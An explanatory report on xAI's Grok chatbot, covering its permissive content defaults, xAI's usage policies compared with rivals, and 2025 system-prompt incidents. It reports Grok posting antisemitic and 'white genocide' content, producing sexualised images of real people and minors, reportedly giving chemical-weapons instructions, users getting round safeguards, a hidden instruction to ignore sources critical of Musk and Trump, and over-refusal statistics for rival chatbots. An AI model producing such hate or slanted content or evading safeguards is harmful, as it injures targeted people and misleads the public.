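# Grok's permissive content defaults and their effect on other AI developers

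## What content defaults are and what xAI promised

Grok is a chatbot and image generator from xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023 with eleven researchers. xAI announced Grok that November and has marketed it ever since as a system that answers questions its rivals decline. Those rivals are chiefly OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

Grok has always been close to Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter. xAI gave it live access to posts on X and first sold it through X subscriptions. In March 2025 xAI bought X Corp., the company that runs the network, in an all-stock deal that valued X at $33 billion and xAI at $80 billion. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026, renamed it SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. The old name lives on in the paperwork: xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* treats "xAI"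 and "SpaceXAI" as interchangeable. (A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards.)

Grok's tie to X matters more than the labels. Most chatbots answer one person in private, while Grok also replies in public threads. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) says that a political slant in Grok could alter public discourse because of Grok's presence on X.

### Where a developer sets a default

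A content default is what a system will or will not produce when the user has changed no settings. OpenAI uses the word "default" more narrowly. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's published rules for model behaviour, describes defaults as "overridable starting points", separate from hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can switch off. Both affect how a chatbot responds to someone who opens it and types a question, so any comparison between chatbots has to cover both.

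A refusal declines a request, either openly or by evading it. Open refusals are easy to spot. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes some that gave no reason and others that cited safety, company policy or local law. In one exchange, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 warned that material criticising governments could be inflammatory and put people at risk.

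Evasion is harder to detect than open refusal because the model still produces something, just not what the user asked for. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro call this soft moderation in a chapter of *That Violates My Policies*, the report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025). They had models write social media posts for and against positions on 19 issues, and used GPT-4o to judge which side each post took. No model refused outright, but when asked to argue "no", OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek argued "yes" 22% of the time, which a count of open refusals would have missed.

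A developer sets content defaults through training, the system prompt, filters, product modes and the usage policy. One borderline request can illustrate all five. Suppose a user asks for an obscene roast of a named senator to print on a protest placard. The request is political and crude, but nothing in it suggests a crime. A cautious developer and a permissive one could easily handle it differently.

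Training comes first because it sets what the model tends to do before anyone gives it instructions. A model trained on examples of polite refusal will decline to write the roast or write a weak one. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes training on demonstrations of appropriate responses. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes two steps: fine-tuning on worked examples that reason through the refusal policy, then reinforcement learning (training by reward) on both harmful and harmless requests to help the model better distinguish them. In both cards, xAI says Grok should refuse users who clearly intend to break the law, but "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries", so a model that had learned this policy well would write the roast.

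Training is also the slower layer to change, because a new rule reaches users only after the developer has trained and released a model that follows it. OpenAI acknowledges that its training can lag behind its written rules, which usually describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and that training sometimes teaches behaviour that conflicts with them.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. If the developer added one sentence against profanity about real people, the same trained model would clean up the senator's roast or decline to write it. xAI has relied heavily on the system prompt. It put Grok 4's basic refusal policy there, and reported that the model then refused almost all of the thousands of plainly criminal requests, in six languages, in an internal test. The model card gives the rates only with the safeguards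 in place, so readers can't check xAI's account of how much the prompt contributed.

System prompts are attractive because developers can change them quickly, and an edit applies to the next conversation. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded xAI telling Grok not to rely on web posts for questions about its own identity, and later adding "even when asked" to the instruction. Mistakes take effect just as quickly. That same month Grok posted antisemitic remarks after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as PBS recounted in *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X*.

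A filter is a separate program that blocks a request or an output before the user sees the result. It can't make a model produce content that the model would otherwise refuse to produce. The classes that xAI names for Grok 4's filters include biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material, and none of them covers the roast. A developer who wanted to block it could add a filter for obscene attacks on politicians without changing the model. Building and testing that filter would take longer than editing a prompt but usually less time than retraining. The filter would probably also block a journalist quoting such an attack.

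Product modes give users some choice over what a chatbot will write. The same chatbot might decline to write a roast in its ordinary mode but write it in a mode labeled as comedy. Strictly, only the mode that is on at the start is a default, though the developer also decides which other modes exist and who can use them. An app update can add or remove a mode.

The usage policy is the developer's published set of rules on what users may ask for and do. It doesn't change the model's output on its own. Grok might write the roast, but the policy might still bar the user from repeatedly sending it to the senator's family, in which case the company would penalize the user's account. OpenAI also separates the two. Its Model Spec covers how the model should behave, and the company has usage policies, monitoring and enforcement in addition. A company can rewrite its usage policy quickly, but users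 won't notice the change until the company enforces it or builds it into the product.

A company can be permissive in one of these places and strict in another. "Less censored" could describe any of them, and xAI has rarely made clear in its advertising which one it means.

### The case against "woke" AI

Musk made this argument before Grok existed. In April 2023, he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI's programmers were "training the AI to lie", or to hold back from comment on sensitive subjects. He said he would build "a maximum truth-seeking AI", even if it offended people. Both quotations are from Oremus's December 2023 Washington Post report, *Elon Musk promised an anti-‘woke’ chatbot. It’s not going as planned*. In July 2023, Musk called politically correct AI "incredibly dangerous" and cited HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001*. xAI would instead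 keep "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not", as quoted in Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*.

On its face, this is an argument about safety. Training a system to give acceptable answers instead of true ones trains it to deceive, and a powerful system that deceives can do great damage. Musk uses "woke" to describe the progressive attitudes that he thinks determine which answers are acceptable.

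Musk's argument is weak where it treats silence as lying. OpenAI had written in February 2023 that it wanted its AI to avoid favouring any political group or taking positions on controversial topics. A chatbot that withholds an opinion on abortion has not said anything false. Musk has a stronger case on uneven treatment. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues recall a 2023 claim that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but refuse to write one praising Donald Trump. If the claim is true, that uneven treatment is a fault, whether or not it counts as lying.

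### The launch and the later claims

xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) carries the date 3 November, and the press had it the next day. Grok was "intended to answer almost anything". It would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", and it had "a rebellious streak". Fortune (2023) took the announcement as a slight dig at competitors. Musk added on X that Grok was "based & loves sarcasm", as PYMNTS reported in *Musk Unveils ‘Spicy’ and ‘Rebellious’ AI Chatbot Grok*; "based" is internet slang for someone who doesn't care what others think. Social Media Today attributed the phrase "anti-woke" to him as well.

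xAI's announcement allowed for some limits on Grok. The company wrote that it wanted to serve people of all political views and to empower users "subject to the law", and that it would work towards reliable safeguards against catastrophic misuse. The announcement included Grok's scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but no evidence for the claim that Grok answers questions other systems reject, such as a count of those questions.

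Paying subscribers to X got access to Grok on 8 December 2023. Business Insider found that it had a "Regular Mode" with matter-of-fact replies and a "Fun Mode" with sarcastic ones. The app's suggested prompts included "Roast this user based on their posts, and be vulgar!" According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's X chatbot Grok launches in English*, the researcher Ethan Mollick thought Grok behaved like a constantly joking version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. On that view, Grok was a fairly ordinary chatbot whose rebelliousness was mostly a matter of tone.

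By 2025, xAI's emphasis had shifted from wit to truth. At the launch of Grok 3 in February, Musk and his team said they wanted a chatbot that did not need to be politically correct, according to Axios's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025). The Independent quoted Musk calling it a "maximally truth-seeking AI", even when the truth conflicts with political correctness. He used the same phrase for Grok 4 in July.

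xAI reported its attempts to measure this in the Grok 4 card. For honesty, it used MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says without that pressure. Grok 4's dishonesty rate was 0.43. For political bias, xAI asked paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and then the reverse, and had another model judge whether the two answers differed in sentiment. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (significant bias), Grok 4 averaged 0.36. Both scores fit poorly with the word "maximally". The card gives no scores for rival models, so a reader can't tell whether Grok was more or less truthful than ChatGPT.

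The other half of xAI's pitch, minimal censorship, has become a threshold for refusing requests. In August 2025, Grok 4's policy was to refuse requests showing clear intent to do severe, imminent harm to others, such as through fraud or hacking. By November, the threshold was clear intent to break the law. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated June, sets it at clear intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity", where dual-use covers work with both legitimate and harmful applications. These changes have widened what Grok should refuse, at least on paper. None of the three versions requires Grok to refuse a request that is merely offensive, which is consistent with the launch announcement.

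### Three promises under one word

"Spicy" has referred to at least three things: answers to contested questions, a rude or joking persona, and sexual content. The 2023 announcement covered the first two but not sexual content. xAI later used the word for Spicy mode, the setting in its image and video tool Grok Imagine that permits sexually suggestive or nude output.

A developer can grant any one of these without the others. OpenAI's rules let a user override a low-ranking default against abuse by asking for a roast, but they still require truthfulness unless the user explicitly asks for something else. Grok also shows that rudeness has little to do with politics. Its fun mode swore, but its politics were close to those of the systems Musk had complained about. *How Chatbots became Political* reports that when the New Zealand researcher David Rozado gave chatbots a battery of political quizzes,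 fun mode came out as a "Democratic Mainstay", more liberal than the median model.

The harms also differ. A bad answer to a political question misleads whoever reads it, a vulgar persona mostly bothers the person who switched it on, and a sexual image of a real woman harms someone who may never have opened the app. Evidence that Grok is permissive about one is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

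### What early users got

Within two weeks of the December launch, users on the political right complained about Grok's answers. Grok said "yes" when asked whether trans women are real women, and when asked why vaccines cause autism, it replied that they don't. The psychologist Jordan Peterson judged it nearly as woke as ChatGPT. Oremus reports that the Washington Post ran its own tests and got the same responses. Musk blamed the internet, which he called "overrun with woke nonsense", and promised "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral".

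Grok answered contested questions directly, as xAI had promised in its announcement. Some customers were disappointed because they had expected particular answers.

Systematic tests showed the same lean. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, ten times each, between December 2023 and January 2024. Most came out left of centre on every test but one. Grok in regular mode also leaned left, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*.

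The study is also relevant to the claim about questions that "most other AI systems" reject. Rozado found that GPT-4 failed to give a usable answer 33% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Instant 31%, mostly because they often claimed to have no political preferences, the habit Musk had attacked. But the average across the 24 chatbots was 11%, and one version of Google's Gemini Pro stayed under 1%. Quiz statements are mild, and Rozado worded his prompts to push for a choice, so these figures can't show how often chatbots rejected more provocative questions. They do suggest that competing chatbots answered ordinary political questions more readily than the advertising implied.

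Musk's explanation is possible but unconfirmed. If internet text were the cause, models trained only on such text, with no later training in conversation, should also lean left. The five that Rozado tested did not appear to, though their answers were so incoherent that he calls the result inconclusive. He also showed that fine-tuning on a modest amount of politically slanted text could move a model to a chosen point on the political spectrum, so xAI could change the lean. Another possible cause emerged in April 2026, when Musk testified that xAI had "partly" developed Grok by distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, in this case those of an OpenAI model. If xAI did this from the first version, it would largely explain the resemblance to ChatGPT.

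Later measurements disagree about how far Grok moved. Rozado's *New results of state of the art LLMs* placed Grok 3 closer to the centre than other leading models. But a May 2025 Stanford working paper by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, cited by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, asked users to judge political slant and found Grok 3's responses highly slanted to the left. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, which had prompted the first complaints in 2023.

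## What xAI's written rules forbid and leave out

Two documents set out what people may do with Grok. The terms of service are xAI's contract with users, and the acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses. xAI has revised both since the start of 2025, so any claim about what it bans should include a date.

### The rules of 2025

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) took effect on 2 January and fits on a page. Users could use Grok "as you see fit" so long as they were good humans, acted safely and responsibly, complied with the law, harmed nobody and respected xAI's guardrails. The examples of illegal use included sexualising or exploiting children, depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner", fraud, defamation, stalking and hacking. Users also couldn't promote serious harm to human life, develop weapons of mass destruction, get around Grok's safeguards without permission, or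 mislead people about the nature and source of its outputs.

Under the heading "Comply with the law", xAI banned all pornographic pictures of real adults, even where they were legal or the person shown had agreed to them. But it didn't define "pornographic". An edit that puts a real woman in a bikini probably isn't pornography in the ordinary sense, and a user who made one could argue that only the vaguer ban on violating someone's privacy applied.

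xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), in the version of 9 June, repeated most of these bans and added a warning. If users chose certain features or typed suggestive or coarse language, Grok might respond with coarse language, crude humour, sexual situations or violence. xAI put this in the paragraph on minimum age, which was 13 with a parent's permission, and urged parents to take care. The previous January, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) had also described an "Unhinged Mode" whose replies were meant to be offensive, "much like an amateur stand-up comic who is still learning the craft". Users had to agree to such material before switching it on.

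Almost everything else was up to the user. Neither document had a rule against insults, profanity, slurs, false claims about public affairs or sexual stories about fictional adults. xAI also made the user responsible for keeping "User Content" within the law, and defined that term to include Grok's outputs as well as the user's prompts. If someone sued xAI over an output, the user had to cover the company's costs. The contract bound only xAI and the user, so a person defamed by Grok could still sue xAI.

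The June terms did not cover Grok on X, where users had to accept X's terms instead. X's terms applied, for example, when someone asked Grok for a picture in a public thread.

### Eight developers compared

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reviewed AI developers' written rules for *That Violates My Policies*. In May and June 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected the terms and usage policies of eight developers: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. They counted a provision as a hate-speech rule if it mentioned hate or banned content that targets people for their identity. They counted it as a disinformation rule if it used the word "disinformation" or "misinformation", or if it barred people from using the service to mislead.

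By their count, seven developers had both kinds of rule and xAI had neither. The table summarises their findings for xAI and its five American and European rivals.

| Developer | Hate speech | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Has a rule, but no closed list of protected groups and no detail on the type of content | Has a rule, but no definition |
| Anthropic | Bans promoting hateful behaviour and discrimination; list of protected traits is open-ended | Bans six kinds of deceptive content, including false medical information |
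| Google | Bans hatred and hate speech without naming groups; may make exceptions for education, documentary, science or art | General definition; cites health as a reason for some restrictions |
| Meta | Some detail on the type of content, but no closed list of protected groups | Has a rule, but no definition |
| Mistral | Bans promoting hate or discrimination on eight listed grounds, from race to caste | General definition; cites elections and health as reasons for some restrictions |
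| xAI | No rule | No rule on false content; bans misleading people about the nature and source of outputs |

These entries describe mid-2025, and rivals have since revised their policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), for example, have an effective date of 20 November 2026.

The finding on hate speech is well supported. The finding on disinformation is less clear-cut than it looks, because xAI did tell users not to mislead people, which might count as a rule under a literal reading of the reviewers' definition. But that instruction covered only a narrow kind of deception. It prohibited passing off a Grok image as a photograph, for example, but not posting a false claim about vaccines and saying that Grok wrote it.

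The reviewers also scored how well each developer's rules protect speech. xAI got 11 out of 16 for its terms and policies, Anthropic came second with 7, and no other developer got more than 4. Most of the reviewers' questions about the quality of a rule didn't apply to xAI, so much of its lead seems to come from having no rule to criticise. Grok 4 came first overall with 43 points to 39.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5, but with Anthropic's score for policies it would have had 39 and come second.

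### The law as the limit

The idea behind xAI's short list is that the law, not the developer's judgement, should limit what users can ask for. xAI hasn't argued for this at length. Its policy aims to maximise users' control while keeping their use lawful, safe and responsible, and the launch announcement had promised to serve users "subject to the law". In December 2025, xAI still set the threshold for refusal at clear intent to commit a crime that risks severe harm to others. Its defence, as far as it has given one, is that adults can choose what they ask for and should be responsible for how they use the output.

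There is a decent argument for this. Legislators pass laws in public, courts interpret them, and voters can vote legislators out, while a company can rewrite its policy in an afternoon. If a few companies supply most chatbots, their private views on what counts as offensive will affect what millions of people can write with these tools.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues criticize vague rules more specifically, using Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires a restriction on speech to be clear, serve a legitimate aim such as public order or the rights of others, and be no broader than necessary. The covenant binds states, so the reviewers applied it to companies by analogy. No developer with a hate-speech or disinformation rule stated the rule's aim clearly, and only Mistral said precisely which groups its hate-speech rule protected. DeepSeek banned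 content that was "offensive" or "vulgar", which could cover the obscene roast of a senator from the previous section and much ordinary political comedy. The think tank's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* had also found, in February 2024, that all the chatbots it reviewed had such policies but that the policies weren't clear or specific enough.

The argument is even stronger for disinformation, because human rights law doesn't let a state ban a statement just for being false. The reviewers give the example of the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. If a user asks whether it did, a chatbot can reasonably give the most reliable information available, but the reviewers think it needs a proper justification for refusing to write a post arguing that it did.

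None of this is an argument for having no rules. The same covenant requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The reviewers want developers to write narrower rules and explain them, and they warn that without a lasting framework a company's approach can change without notice. That warning applies to xAI too, since it has not promised users in writing that Grok will stay as open as it is.

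### Whose law?

The bigger problem for the principle is that laws differ between countries. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues scored six jurisdictions on how well they protect speech in generative AI, and gave the United States 93.8% and China 12.0%. Chinese rules require AI systems to conform to "socialist core values", so a developer that followed local law everywhere would have to give Chinese users a chatbot that Musk would presumably call censored. Following American law everywhere instead would break the law in many democracies.

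American and European laws on hate speech also differ widely. Praise for Hitler is generally protected speech in the United States but can be a crime in Germany. When Grok posted such praise in July 2025, members of a US Senate task force complained to Musk in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). They wrote that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, and called xAI's failure to take reasonable measures against hate speech "reckless". They were asking for more than American law requires. Grok's posts were also public on X, where people in Germany can read replies that are lawful in the United States.

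Musk himself hasn't treated every country's law as a fair limit. In January 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked it and Britain threatened action against X. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Musk's reply that Britain would seek "any excuse for censorship". He may be right about Britain, but his objection only works if there is some standard for judging laws, and xAI's policy doesn't supply one.

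Deferring to local law can also spread a country's censorship beyond its borders. The Oversight Board tested models from five other developers and found them significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The Board doesn't claim that the developers intended this, and Grok was not among the models it names. Still, the result shows how a chatbot would behave if it took its limits from such governments.

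Most laws on speech punish what a person does with words, such as publishing a libel or sending a threat. A chatbot has to decide whether to help before any of that happens, with only the request to go on, and a novelist and a blackmailer might ask for the same letter. xAI has Grok look for clear intent, but Grok must still judge whether intent is clear, and xAI decides through training how suspicious it should be.

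### Bans that nothing enforced

A hate-speech clause in xAI's usage policy would not on its own have prevented Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, because a user who asks an ordinary question breaks no rule, even if Grok's reply is antisemitic.

The clearest example of an unenforced ban concerns children. xAI's rule against sexualising them was a year old when Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Grok had created and published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently violating that policy. The images were later taken down, and xAI didn't respond to requests for comment. Asianet Newsable's *Grok Attributes Surge in Sexual Images to Lapse in Safeguards* quotes a Grok post attributing the images to "lapses in safeguards". A chatbot's account of its own failure is weak evidence of the cause, but the images show that the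 safeguards didn't enforce the ban. In mid-January, xAI announced what Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) describes as technical measures against sexualised edits of images of real people.

A model can also be more permissive than its developer's written rules suggest. Meta and Mistral both had rules on hate speech and disinformation in 2025, yet their models answered 95% of the contested but lawful prompts in a test by the Future of Free Speech, compared with 100% for Grok.

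### What xAI changed

xAI's contract with users changed little for some time after January 2026. Visualping's *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms* (2025) lists changes from a November 2025 revision, but they concern xAI's online encyclopedia and the rules on when and where users can sue. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective 10 April, kept the warning about sexual situations and nearly the same list of prohibited uses, and still did not specifically ban undressing people in pictures.

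That ban appeared in the acceptable use policy. It forbids undressing or "nudifying" real people, or otherwise altering their image to show them in an intimate or sexual context. The new wording covers far more than "pornographic" did, and a bikini edit would be hard to defend under it. *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the clause from a copy captured on 12 July. The clause may be older, since another ConductAtlas (2026) record lists a policy update on 11 May.

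The current version, the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), took effect on 14 August 2026 and is published under xAI's new name, SpaceXSI. It no longer includes the phrase "as you see fit". The 2025 policy prohibited users from promoting illegal activities, and this one adds "harmful, or abusive" activities, words that xAI already used in its terms. It also bans animal cruelty, deceptive impersonation and the fabrication of documents, evidence "or other information". It is more explicit than before about local law, prohibiting users from generating content that is illegal "in the relevant jurisdiction".

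SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 27 October, bars Australian users from asking for depictions of "abhorrent or offensive fetish or fantasy practices", a ban that the general policy doesn't contain. Australian users also may not access adult material until xAI has established that they are 18. The terms promise safeguards for minors everywhere "as required by applicable law". The warning about coarse language and sexual situations remains, as does the minimum age of 13, and Grok on X still falls under X's terms.

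The policy still has no hate-speech rule and doesn't mention disinformation. But xAI has moved somewhat away from treating the law as the only limit, and some of its new wording is as vague as the rivals' rules that free-speech advocates criticised. For instance, users may no longer portray a person "in a false light". American privacy law has a claim of that name, with its own tests and exceptions, but xAI doesn't spell out any of them. A user who wants a cartoon of a senator taking a bribe can't tell from the policy whether such satire is allowed.

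## How the system prompt loosens Grok's answers, and what went wrong

xAI writes its usage policy for the people who use Grok, and its system prompt for Grok itself. A few new words in the prompt can change Grok's answers within hours.

Four such changes to Grok had effects that outsiders could see, though some of them had little to do with permissiveness. A prompt can make a chatbot refuse fewer requests, but it can also make it bring up hostile material that nobody asked for or favour its owner's opinions. Grok did all three in 2025.

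### February 2025: protecting Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. Within days, users asked it who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and it listed Donald Trump first, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Igor Babuschkin, the xAI cofounder who led its engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". As a stopgap, xAI added a line to the prompt that kept Grok from commenting on death penalty cases.

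Grok 3 had also been calling Musk the biggest source of misinformation. By 23 February, an X user known as Wyatt Walls had posted screenshots of another new line in the system prompt, which told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Babuschkin confirmed that Grok had temporarily stopped using such sources. The line didn't forbid criticism outright. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that Walls still got a profane reply from Grok about what both men post on X.

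Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk had no part in it. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Grok 3 was then less than a week old, so the line can't have affected it for more than a week. When Fortune tried the same prompts for Nolan's report, Grok answered, "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation."

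Babuschkin presented the episode as a success for openness, because users had been able to read the prompt and catch the problem. However, the prompt also instructed Grok never to display it, which Babuschkin said was only to stop the text from appearing in replies by accident. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people at xAI could change Grok's prompt without review.

The correction may not have lasted. On 13 April, The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk or Trump as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. Both now replied that the answer was hard to determine, even when the reporter rephrased the question. The Decoder took this consistency as a sign that the change was deliberate. That is a reasonable guess, but this time The Decoder had no line from the system prompt to support it.

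The February instruction made Grok less open by restricting lawful criticism of two powerful men, although xAI was selling it as uncensored. Critics quoted by VentureBeat contrasted this restriction with Grok 3's permissiveness on far more dangerous subjects. Linus Ekenstam, a software founder, claimed the model had given him hundreds of pages of instructions for making chemical weapons. He later said that xAI had added safeguards, but that users could still get around some of them.

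### May 2025: the "white genocide" replies

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok answered unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that white people there are the victims of a campaign of extermination. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who wanted to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary. Others had asked about cuts to Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, or about HBO renaming its streaming service.

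Grok didn't reliably endorse the theory. It told the person asking about Scherzer that the claim was "highly debated". In a reply quoted by Fortune (2025), it said courts and experts attributed the killings to general crime, and that it was "skeptical of both narratives". Whoever edited the prompt changed the subject of Grok's replies but had much less control over their conclusions.

xAI confirmed on the evening of 15 May that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the X reply bot at about 3:15 the previous morning, Pacific time. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which xAI said violated its policies and values. xAI didn't publish the instruction or say who wrote it. Grok told Fortune that its creators had explicitly directed it to accept the "white genocide" narrative, and it gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what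 it presented as the text. Platformer rightly warned against relying on either, since chatbots make things up about their own instructions too.

Grok's behavior was better evidence. Before xAI's statement, two computer scientists had told the news site 404 Media that the system prompt was the likely cause. Someone who wanted to change a chatbot's output quickly, and didn't care about the effect on its other answers, would edit the system prompt. Platformer contrasts this with a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic made Claude constantly bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had to find and amplify the features inside the model that represented the bridge, which took far more work than editing a prompt.

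Suspicion fell on Musk, who often shares claims about violence against white South Africans. The day before the replies began, he had reposted a video of roadside crosses, each of which supposedly stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide* guessed that Musk had then ordered the change or made it himself, but acknowledged that it had no proof and that employees might have acted on their own to please him. The timing suggests a connection to Musk's repost, but is consistent with either explanation.

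The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them. Soon afterwards, a user asked Grok how many Jews Hitler had killed, and it expressed scepticism about the accepted figure of six million because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". According to the news item *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*, xAI attributed this answer to the same unauthorised change. If xAI is right, an instruction about South Africa affected what Grok said about the Holocaust.

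Another cause is possible. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the prompts xAI published that week described Grok as "extremely skeptical". A chatbot with that instruction might well cast doubt on an established historical figure even if no rogue employee was involved.

### Publishing the prompts

xAI promised three remedies in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It would add checks so that employees couldn't edit the prompt without review, since the person responsible had got around the existing process. And it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

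xAI kept the first promise, at least in part, by publishing prompts for both the Grok assistant and the bot that replies on X in a public GitHub repository. This put it ahead of most of its rivals. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found that OpenAI, Google and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic published Claude's, but without the part that describes the tools the model can use.

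A published prompt lets outsiders see when the wording changed and compare it with what the chatbot did next. They still have to trust that the published file matches what the model receives, and in July it apparently didn't.

### July 2025: the antisemitic posts

Musk announced on Friday 4 July 2025 that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". He had been complaining that Grok parroted the established media, and had asked X users for "divisive facts" that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". On Sunday evening, xAI added lines to the published prompt that instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", so long as it could substantiate them. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* gives the time as 7:01 pm on the US east coast, and notes that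 xAI might have made other changes it didn't publish.

By xAI's account, an update to the code that feeds the X bot added a set of old instructions to the prompt at about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces xAI's list. The instructions described Grok as "maximally based" and "extremely skeptical". Grok had to mention any news or world event that a post related to. It should also match the post's tone and "reply to the post just like a human".

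By Tuesday Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting praise of Hitler. Much of this happened in threads about the recent floods in Texas, where some posts appeared to celebrate the deaths of children. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*, one user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with such posts, and Grok chose Hitler. Grok also wrongly attributed an account to a woman called Cindy Steinberg and made antisemitic remarks about her. CBS News found that Grok acknowledged the mistake several times and then returned to the remarks, sometimes in the same conversation.

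xAI switched off the bot on X at 3:13 pm Pacific time on Tuesday, about 16 hours after the update. It said that its other Grok services were unaffected.

xAI and Musk changed their explanations over the next few days. On Tuesday, xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which sounds like a filter. On Wednesday, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and he later blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it. Late on Friday, xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and gave a technical explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

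The underlying model was not at fault, xAI said. Its engineers had run ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see which of them cause an effect. They traced the behaviour to three of the added instructions:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them in its response.
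- Grok should reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already contained.

According to xAI, the combination led Grok to set aside its "core values" in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech. This is plausible, since a reply that matches the tone of people trading slurs will probably contain slurs too. But xAI published no figures from its experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed, or whether any of them would have caused this behavior alone.

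xAI deleted the added instructions, reran simulations of the posts and threads that had set Grok off, and added monitoring and new checks before release. It also took the permission to be politically incorrect out of Grok 3's prompt. Yet when Grok 4 came out that week, its prompt again allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. xAI evidently didn't think that this permission was the main problem.

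The incident also exposed a weakness in xAI's transparency. The line about offending politically correct people doesn't appear in the published history of Grok's prompts. Willison noted this and called the publishing process inadequate. The omission fits xAI's account that code elsewhere had added the line, but anyone who checked GitHub on the morning of 8 July would have seen a prompt without the instructions xAI later blamed. Willison also reproduced an exchange in which Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of the new model, declined to show its prompt and confirmed that it had instructions not to.

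xAI said, too, that it normally tests the bot's prompt before release against the range of personas found on X. It didn't explain how this update had reached the public despite those tests.

### The Grok 4 Fast retest

The best measurement of what a prompt can do came from a less publicized test by SpeechMap, a volunteer project that measures how often models help with requests for controversial speech. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model that xAI released in September 2025, scored about 78%, while xAI's models usually scored above 90%.

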